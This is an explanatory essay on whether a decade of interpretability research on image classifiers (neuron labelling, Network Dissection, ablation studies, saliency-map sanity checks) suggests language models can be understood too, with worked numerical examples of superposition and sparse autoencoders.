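# What a decade of research on image classifiers suggests about understanding language models

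## The argument from image classifiers and what counts as understanding a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Researchers can print out every weight without knowing how the network arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks reach their answers, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that does this by studying their internal computations. Chris Olah, then a research scientist at Google, wrote in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (2018) that networks recognised images far more accurately than any program people wrote directly, yet researchers did not really know how a network told a Retriever from a Beagle.

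By late 2019 Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI and was fairly hopeful. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out Olah's reasons in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum. In the comments, Ben Pace remarked that Olah seemed to see no principled reason why progress should stop short of full understanding. Olah agreed, and addressed the objection he usually heard: "models with X are different and your approach won't work", where X might be language, size or several other things. He called the worry reasonable, but offered what he called a small consideration against it. As he remembered it, nobody in 2013 expected researchers to get as far with vision models as they since had, and many thought it impossible to really understand such models. He suggested that critics who now say the same of the next kind of network may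 be "moving the goal post".

In premises, and in a stronger form than Olah gave it, the argument runs:

1. Around 2013 researchers took image-classifying networks to be opaque.
2. Over the following years researchers explained a substantial part of how those networks work.
3. Language models resemble image classifiers in whatever made the explaining possible.
4. So language models will probably yield too.

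Olah's own conclusion was weaker than line 4. He held only that a difference between two kinds of network should not settle the matter in advance. One surprise is enough to support that claim, but showing that the pessimists will be wrong a second time requires much more evidence.

The evidence on premise 1 comes from the doubts of 2013 and the tests that followed. Olah's comment is only a recollection by someone with a stake in the answer. Premise 2 depends on four bodies of work: controlled tests of heat maps and generated images, the reverse-engineering of InceptionV1 (Google's 2014 image classifier), attempts to predict classifiers' behavior from their internals, and the return to vision networks after 2024. Premise 3 can be tested against the record of language models since 2019 and the dispute over their neurons. The step to line 4 is a forecast, and the closing sections treat it as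 one.

Premises 2 and 3 had visible weaknesses from the start. Four months after Hubinger's post, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In* that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". On the resemblance between kinds of network, Olah had a theory that stronger models form crisper concepts. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports Olah's example that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He also reports Olah's guess that the trend would hold until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would become alien. Daniel Filan later reviewed the post and found this argument unconvincing. He pointed out that a network may use concepts that people find easy, but people may still fail to recover them from its wiring, a problem neuroscientists have with brains.

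### From pixels to a label, and from text to the next word

An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The numbers pass through a stack of layers of neurons. A neuron here is a small calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, a step called ReLU. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation, which serves as an input to the next layer.

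InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars. Olah and colleagues found that it combines the outputs of earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels, with positive weights for windows at the top of its patch of the image and for wheels at the bottom. In an example with invented numbers, the window neuron outputs 2 and has a weight of 0.5, the wheel neuron outputs 3 and has a weight of 0.6, and the constant is −1. The sum is 1 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.8, so the car neuron is active. If the car is upside down, the windows and wheels fall where the weights are negative, say −0.4 each. The sum is then −0.8 − 1.2 − 1 = −3, and the neuron outputs zero.

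Networks of this type apply the same small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, at every position in the image, so each neuron produces one number per position. The final layer has one output for each possible label, and the network chooses the label with the highest score. Training starts with random weights. For each photograph in a very large labelled collection, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the correct label's score.

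Most language models are transformers, which have a different plan. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces a score for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and carries one such vector per position from the first layer to the last. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer never replaces it, only adds to it. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

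h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, the step that moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns weights to the tokens before it and adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a much longer list, applies ReLU or a similar function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long list are the MLP neurons, the closest counterparts to the neurons in an image classifier.

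The final vector equals the starting vector plus whatever each attention step and each MLP added, so a researcher can examine what one particular neuron contributed. Individual entries of the residual stream are harder to interpret. ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes individual neurons distinct units, but the residual stream has no such preferred axes. If a researcher rotated all its axes and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave as before. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) named the residual stream and attention as the two deep differences from image networks. He also briefly mentioned a third difference, that transformers show much more superposition, which has caused most of the difficulty in interpreting them.

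### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve, a dog's head or the name of a city. It can correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. The term is loose, and Olah admitted in the 2023 talk that he had no compelling definition. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition than most, requiring that a feature's activation predict the concept and that changing that activation change what the model does.

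A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognisable computation. For example, features that detect windows and wheels form a small circuit with the car feature they connect to. Olah often compares a trained network to a compiled program for which no source code ever existed. The features correspond to variables and the weights to instructions, and the researcher's job is to write the missing source code.

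Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make a network harder to understand because the weights between them are hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered separately.

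The leading explanation, though disputed, is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a very small network, which had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but kept all five when each was rarely active.

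Packing features this way is worthwhile only if interfering features are rarely active together. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each 72 degrees from its neighbours. A single feature active at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour, and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so both disappear, and the absent feature between them appears at 0.31.

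The gain can be enormous in larger networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. A thousand features, with at most three active at once, allow about 167 million patterns.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending their results from toy models to real networks, but they reported that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata goes further and rejects the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, including one he helped discover.

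### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, the obvious remedy is to pull them apart again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. Its encoder takes a vector of activations h from one place in the model and produces a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an estimate ĥ by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength. A layer of 512 neurons with an eightfold expansion yields 4,096 candidate features. Training lowers this quantity, averaged over a large body of text:

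loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of the strengths of all active features, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ gives shorter explanations and worse reconstructions. The decoder's directions normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.

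Suppose one neuron stands for red and another for blue. The activations (1, 1) then mean purple, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* treats as red and blue in superposition. Suppose an autoencoder has directions for red (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and a third halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). With λ at 0.1, it can rebuild (1, 1) without error in two ways. Using red and blue, each at strength 1, gives a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while using the halfway direction alone, at strength 1.41, gives a penalty of 0.14. Training favours the option with the lower penalty, and reduces the strength to 1.36 because this lowers the penalty by more than the small error it adds.

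So the autoencoder produces a purple feature. The loss doesn't show whether the original model uses purple as one thing or uses red and blue separately. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and watch what the model does. The autoencoder may not always be necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do.

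### Four levels of understanding

Researchers disagree widely about how much anyone understands of the same networks. Cammarata writes that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings is understood, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage. These claims need not conflict, because "understand" can refer to very different achievements. The scale below separates those achievements; it was devised for this comparison and is not a standard in the field.

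1. Describing what a unit responds to.
2. Showing its causal role, meaning what changes in the network's output because of it.
3. Explaining how the weights compute it.
4. Accounting for the whole network.

The cat-and-car neuron is at level 1. Researchers listed its triggers by collecting the photographs that activate it most and generating images that activate it even more strongly. Such lists may need revision. In 2020, Olah and colleagues said that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars share, but *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata, a co-author, now says it responds to a V shape common to both.

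A neuron in Meta's language model Llama shows what level 2 adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how neurons affect the output as well as what activates them, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron never mentions John. Those inputs seem unrelated until one considers the neuron's effect, which is to promote the same word.

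The standard example for level 3 is a curve detector in InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to curved edges at one angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for it. Four concern its responses to generated images, photographs, synthetic curves, and rotated pictures that gradually silence one detector and activate the next in the family. The other three come from the circuit. The weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors are positive along the path of the curve when the angles agree, and negative when they are opposed. Later neurons for circles and spirals use the detector as one would expect. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand from their account of the algorithm, and the copy behaved much like the original. I would not call even this complete, and neither did they, because they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

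Understanding a single neuron is not enough to reach level 4. Researchers would have to explain those leftover weights in the curve detector too, and then do the same for every other neuron. Olah imagined the result as a translation of the network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. When Wei Dai asked under Hubinger's post what would make such a translation faithful, Gabriel Goh of Olah's team proposed that the interpretable version must be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. Cammarata calls an improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, but one expert's sense of understanding is a lower standard than Goh's test.

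All four levels concern understanding a particular trained network. In the same thread, Steven Byrnes distinguished this from understanding why a design or training method works well, which is a different science and may advance without an understanding of any particular network.

A separate, practical test of an explanation is whether it has helped people find or fix a fault that other methods had missed. Olah's team had a game for measuring this, in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must then work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the errors. Understanding a network well does not guarantee practical success. Olah gave an example from his own team's work. They had found the one place in InceptionV1 where neurons for three-dimensional curvature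 form, and concluded that adding neurons there might help. Meanwhile, somebody else got much better results by adding layers more or less at random and trying a dozen other tweaks.

A crude tool may also reveal a real fault without explaining much. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may not be able to control a behaviour reliably even after they have identified and causally tested the mechanism behind it.

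### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting starts from the success rate or average duration of similar past cases, and only then adjusts for what is special about the case at hand. To estimate how long a new kitchen will take, for example, a forecaster first asks how long other people's kitchens took, instead of adding up the planned steps. This guards against persuasive stories about why the present case is unlike all the others, and Olah appeals to the same discipline in the remark about "models with X". The method's weak point is the choice of cases, because nearly any project belongs to several classes with different records.

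The reference class here is tiny. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability without prior knowledge, puts the chance of success at (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). If image classifiers are the only case, the estimate for language models is 2/3 if image classifiers count as a success and 1/3 if they count as a failure. The same history could easily count as a success at level 3 and a failure at level 4, so the choice of level changes the forecast even before we consider anything about language models.

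The comparison with image classifiers should also account for the effort that understanding them took. Olah said that he spent roughly his first three years mostly on false starts, and needed about two more to learn how to use DeepDream, an early method of generating images from a network, as a scientific tool. A forecaster judging the work on image classifiers after three years would have concluded that it had failed.

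In his review of Hubinger's post, Filan raised a less discussed case, the game of go, where strong open-source programs had been available for a couple of years. Players had learned a great deal from the programs' moves, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about go from the programs' internals, and he could not tell whether anyone had tried hard enough. If go counts as a failure and vision as a success, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half that the next case will be a success.

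## Whether single neurons mean anything: the doubts of 2013 and the tests that followed

In 2012 AlexNet won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wrote that there was "no clear understanding" of why such networks performed so well. They found this deeply unsatisfactory as science, and it also reduced the design of better networks to trial and error. Researchers often displayed what the first layer had learned, since its weights apply directly to pixels, but they had few methods for the layers above.

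Zeiler and Fergus complained that knowledge was missing. A month later, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a result suggesting that the obvious way to get that knowledge was a mistake.

### The comparison with random directions

The obvious way is to collect the images that activate a neuron most, as researchers later did for the cat-and-car neuron, and see what they have in common. Szegedy and colleagues wrote this as a formula. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that an image x produces in one layer. The usual search looks for the images with the largest value of

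⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i, so that the product is simply the activation of neuron i. They then replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers, v, and looked for the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and an image produces the activations (2, 0, 1). The image's score for the first neuron is 2. Its score for the random direction (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. If meaning is found in individual neurons, the images with the highest scores for a random direction should have no clear theme.

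They weren't. In a network for handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a round stroke at the top. Photographs in AlexNet gave the same impression. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual neurons. They pointed to vectors that represent words, where other researchers had found rich meaning in directions although the individual entries probably carried none. (The paper is better known for its other finding, adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it.)

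The comparison seemed decisive because earlier work lacked this control. People had argued that neurons were meaningful by showing rows of similar images, but random directions produced rows that looked just as similar. If neurons were no better than random directions, explaining a network neuron by neuron would mean using an arbitrary set of parts.

But the evidence was thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, from a few rows of pictures, without a score. They also looked only at the top of each ranking, which shows little about how a neuron responds to the thousands of other images. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) called such subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation methods in general, because the people inspecting the pictures are usually the ones who invented the method.

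### How many people thought it was impossible?

The argument from image classifiers requires that some people in 2013 wrongly thought the models couldn't be understood, not just that the models were poorly understood at the time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei writes that the conventional wisdom "for decades" was that understanding these models was impossible. But Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah, so he is hardly an independent witness, and he was writing more than a decade later.

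The papers of the time are milder, and none of the three discussed here claims that nobody could ever find out what networks learn. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that insight was lacking, then presented a way to get some, and ended by calling the features "far from random, uninterpretable patterns". Szegedy and colleagues wrote that networks learn "uninterpretable solutions" and that inspecting single units had so far done little more than confirm some intuitions, but they thought methods applied to the whole network could be useful. A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, still described the nature of what networks learn as unclear.

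Researchers had already studied the question in previous decades. Barez and colleagues trace attempts to interpret hidden neurons back to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986, and describe how Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small language network word by word in 1991.

Published papers are a biased sample, because people who think a project is hopeless seldom write a paper about it. The view does come up in conversation. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists the belief that interpretability "cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense" among the positions he often meets. So Olah may well be right about what his colleagues told him in 2013. But the published record supports only a weaker version of premise 1: researchers did not understand these networks, and one prominent paper gave a specific reason to doubt that single neurons were the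 right units to study, a doubt that could be tested.

### Projections and crowd workers

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a neuron, so they ran the network approximately in reverse. They kept one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and passed the result down towards the pixels. AlexNet's max-pooling steps keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and lose its exact position, so they recorded those positions when running the network forwards and put the values back there when running it in reverse. They then applied ReLU and a flipped copy of the layer's weights, and repeated the procedure for each layer below.

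The resulting pictures showed corners and coloured edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the nine image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that it responded to the grass behind the objects.

As a check, they slid a grey square across an image and recorded changes in the neuron's activity and the network's output. Covering the face of a Pomeranian reduced the activity of the most active neuron and made the correct label much less probable. The network then labelled the image "tennis ball", since it also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, however, the most active neuron responded to the lettering, while the network's output depended most on the wheel. The strongest response in a layer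 was therefore a poor guide to what the output depended on, which is the gap between levels 1 and 2.

The work also had an early practical use. The pictures showed that AlexNet's first layer had learned mostly very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between, and that the second layer contained artefacts because the first moved its grid of weights four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the grid from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The share of images for which the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. Potts reasonably cites this as a case of interpretability improving a model, but the faults were in the two lowest layers, and fixing them did not require knowing what a high-level neuron meant.

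Each projection inherits some of the layout of one particular image, because the stored positions come from that image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that in a network without max-pooling, the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. Zeiler and Fergus also projected only neurons, never random directions, so their work did not answer Szegedy's objection.

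Zhou and colleagues had outsiders judge what neurons responded to. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries, with no labels for the objects in them. For each neuron, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most. The workers described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit. To catch careless workers, the researchers added three images that certainly didn't belong. In each layer, roughly 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

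Many of these neurons detected objects. In the last layer that keeps track of position, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each set covering different appearances of the object. Detecting objects was useful for telling places apart. The number of neurons for each kind of object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for this task, but only at 0.54 with how common it was. Still, 115 of the 256 neurons in that layer did not detect objects. The workers here also saw only the top images for neurons, not for random directions, so a sceptic could reply that random directions would have done as well.

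### Network Dissection and the rotation test

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a score that anyone could calculate for any direction. They first merged several collections of images in which people had marked which pixels belong to which thing. The result, called Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The scoring then has three steps:

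1. Find the activation that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, and highlight the areas where it does.
2. For each concept, divide the area that is both highlighted and labelled with the concept by the area that is either. This is the overlap score, or intersection over union.
3. Give the neuron the label of the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

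*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that neuron 150 in VGG-16, a larger network also trained on places, scored 0.09 for airplanes. The paper uses a slightly different version of the method, which highlights the top 1% and takes its labels from another network. A neuron would get this score if it highlighted 50 squares, airplanes covered 59, and nine squares were in both groups. The combined area would be 50 + 59 − 9 = 100 squares, so the score would be 9/100. The neuron counts as a detector even though, in this example, 41 of its 50 squares miss the airplanes.

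This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even an accurate neuron can get a low score. In the 2017 version a neuron highlights only 0.5% of the total area, so if a concept covers 5% of it, a neuron that highlights only areas inside the concept can score at most 0.1. A neuron that highlighted areas at random would score about 0.0025 for a concept covering 0.5%, a sixteenth of the threshold. Neuron 150 also passed a separate test on ImageNet photographs that the network had not been trained on. Although "airplane" was not among the network's training labels, a simple cut-off on the neuron's activation distinguished airplanes from other things with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

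Bau and colleagues also compared the automatic labels with descriptions written by people for neurons in an AlexNet trained on places. Raters first confirmed which neurons had a good human description. A second group then judged those descriptions again, and raters also judged the automatic labels for the same neurons.

| Layer | Neurons with a confirmed human description | Human descriptions accepted on second check | Automatic labels accepted |
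|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

Even in the best layer, a quarter of the 256 neurons had no description that raters would confirm, and the automatic method found an acceptable label for only about 138. Some failures come from the method's vocabulary, since a neuron that detects something missing from Broden gets a low score however clear its meaning. Other labels are debatable. For example, people described one neuron as detecting windows, while the method matched it to a chequered texture.

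With this score, Bau and colleagues could repeat Szegedy's comparison properly. They randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones. In a layer with one neuron for dogs and one for snow, for example, a 45-degree rotation would produce one axis equal to 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × snow and another equal to 0.71 × snow − 0.71 × dog. An image with dog at 2 and snow at 0 would then have the values (1.42, −1.42). Rotating back recovers the original values, so no information is lost, but the first axis now responds to both dogs and snow and matches neither label well.

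The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did, whereas they should have matched about as many if Szegedy and colleagues were right. The number of matched concepts fell steadily as the rotation grew. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, reports ten further rotations on each of two networks, with a clear drop in matched concepts in both. It also confirms that the rotation leaves the information usable, because after the researchers retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation.

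The test is a good answer because the random directions carried the same information as the neurons, and each had the same 1,197 chances of a lucky match. It also explains what Szegedy and colleagues saw, since looking only at the top-ranked images hid the difference between neurons and random directions. One rotated axis looked like a consistent detector of heads in its top images, but its overlap score across the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron.

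Two gaps remain. First, Szegedy and colleagues centered their claim on the last feature layer, which in AlexNet is fully connected. Each neuron there produces one number for the whole image and highlights no particular area, so Network Dissection cannot score it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that these neurons tend to respond to mixtures, in one case a yellow dog and a bathtub, and concluded that people knew little about their precise function. Szegedy's claim may therefore be closer to the truth in that layer. Second, the rotation test shows only that neurons are more interpretable than random directions. Other, carefully chosen directions might be more interpretable than neurons, and researchers who train sparse autoencoders hope to find them.

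Network Dissection also gave mixed support to Olah's theory that stronger models form crisper concepts. Among networks trained on the same images, the number of distinct concepts rose from AlexNet to InceptionV1 to VGG to ResNet. But batch normalization, a training aid that rescales the activations in each layer, sharply reduced the number of concepts while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. The training task also mattered. Versions of AlexNet that learned without human labels, for instance by colouring grey photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. This need not be a bad sign for language models, which also learn mostly without such labels, because Bau and colleagues later found neurons for trees and doors in an image generator trained without labels.

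### Removing neurons

A neuron can match a concept perfectly and still do nothing for the network's answer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at DeepMind by setting neurons to zero and measuring the damage. They compared the damage with each neuron's class selectivity, which is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for ambulances and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

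Selective neurons turned out to be no more important than others. In a small network for digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less harm, though most of that effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on single directions than networks that had learned something general. They warned that methods based on highly selective neurons might be misleading, but acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A neuron that detects wheels responds to cars, bicycles and tow trucks, so its class selectivity is low even though its meaning is clear.

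Three of the researchers behind Network Dissection replied within months. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that selective neurons matter little to overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. When they removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points, so it barely shows in overall accuracy. Measured by the drop in the worst-hit class, selective neurons were more important than unselective ones.

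Picking the worst of 365 classes will sometimes turn up a large drop by chance, but Zhou and colleagues found that removing a neuron did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. They removed a random direction by rotating the layer, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. This extends the rotation test from what neurons match to how they affect classification.

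Bau and colleagues ran the fullest version of the experiment in 2020, on the 512 neurons in the last layer of VGG-16 that retains information about position. They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other places, a task on which random guessing is 50% accurate.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
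| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four neurons most important for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just those four lowered accuracy on that class to 64.0%. On average across all 365 classes, removing the top 20 neurons for a class reduced accuracy to near chance, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the neurons on one set of images and measured the effect of removing them on another, so the result is not an artefact of the selection. However, they chose the 20 by how much removing each one lowered accuracy, not by how well anyone could describe it. The results link importance to meaning more loosely, in that neurons important to many classes tended to match concepts better than those important to one class or none.

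On the scale of four levels, this work reached level 1 for perhaps half to three quarters of the neurons in the best-studied layers, and level 2 for a good number of them. Crowd workers produced the first descriptions within a year of Szegedy's paper. The scored comparison with random directions came three years and four months after the paper, and the removal experiments that measured damage class by class came four and a half years after it. None of these studies explained how the weights turn edges and textures into a detector for beds.

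## Heat maps and generated images in controlled tests

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, December 2013) described two ways to get a picture out of an image classifier. A saliency map is a heat map that marks which pixels of a photograph matter most for the network's answer. In feature visualization, a computer generates an image that maximizes the score for a class or the activation of one neuron. Both grew into families of methods, and developers often chose between variants by how convincing the pictures looked. Controlled tests of heat maps came about four and a half years later, and tests of generated images later still, and both tools did worse than people would have expected from the pictures.

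### The gradient as a heat map

Suppose a network's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves approximately like one:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Here S_c is the score for class c, and w is the gradient, a list of how quickly the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. At each pixel, the heat map shows the largest absolute value of the gradient across the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

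These maps do contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and his co-authors used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although they had not trained their network on any boxes. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own group's entry the year before, both of which were trained on boxes. But a map that locates the dog in a photograph doesn't necessarily show what the network used to recognise it.

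The gradient can also miss pixels that matter. For example, a score might equal a pixel's value x until x reaches 1, and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map shows the pixel as irrelevant, although blacking it out would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients, a variant from 2017, averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the average by the pixel's value. In this example the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the pixel's contribution to the score.

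Other variants were designed to produce cleaner pictures. Guided BackProp sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which gives crisp outlines. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer, weights each neuron's activation map by how strongly that neuron affects the score, and adds up the results to get a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the outputs of these two methods.

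### Scrambling the network

If a heat map explains a network, a different network should produce a different map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random numbers, working down from the top layer and redrawing the heat maps as they went, until nothing the network had learned was left. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

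The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, since their maps changed a lot when the network was randomized. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps of a bird looked the same whether the network was trained or random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its signed pixel values lost all rank correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a retrospective on heat maps, counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

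The bird stays visible because some methods multiply the gradient by the image. Take a row of five pixels from a white digit on a black background, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and a random gradient, (0.4, −0.7, 0.3, −0.9, 0.2). Their product is (0, 0, 0.3, −0.9, 0), which is nonzero only at the digit's pixels, even though the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, especially those from Guided BackProp.

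This result also affects older evidence, because Guided BackProp builds on the projections that Zeiler and Fergus used to show what AlexNet's neurons respond to. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and others, also from 2018, which found that both methods seem to partly recover the input image. Some of the sharpness of those projected dog faces may therefore have come from the photographs.

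Defenders of the methods replied that the test was unfair. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map could highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only objects from one list of five determined the label. The Guided BackProp map marked just the espresso for a trained network, but both halves for an untrained one. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks.

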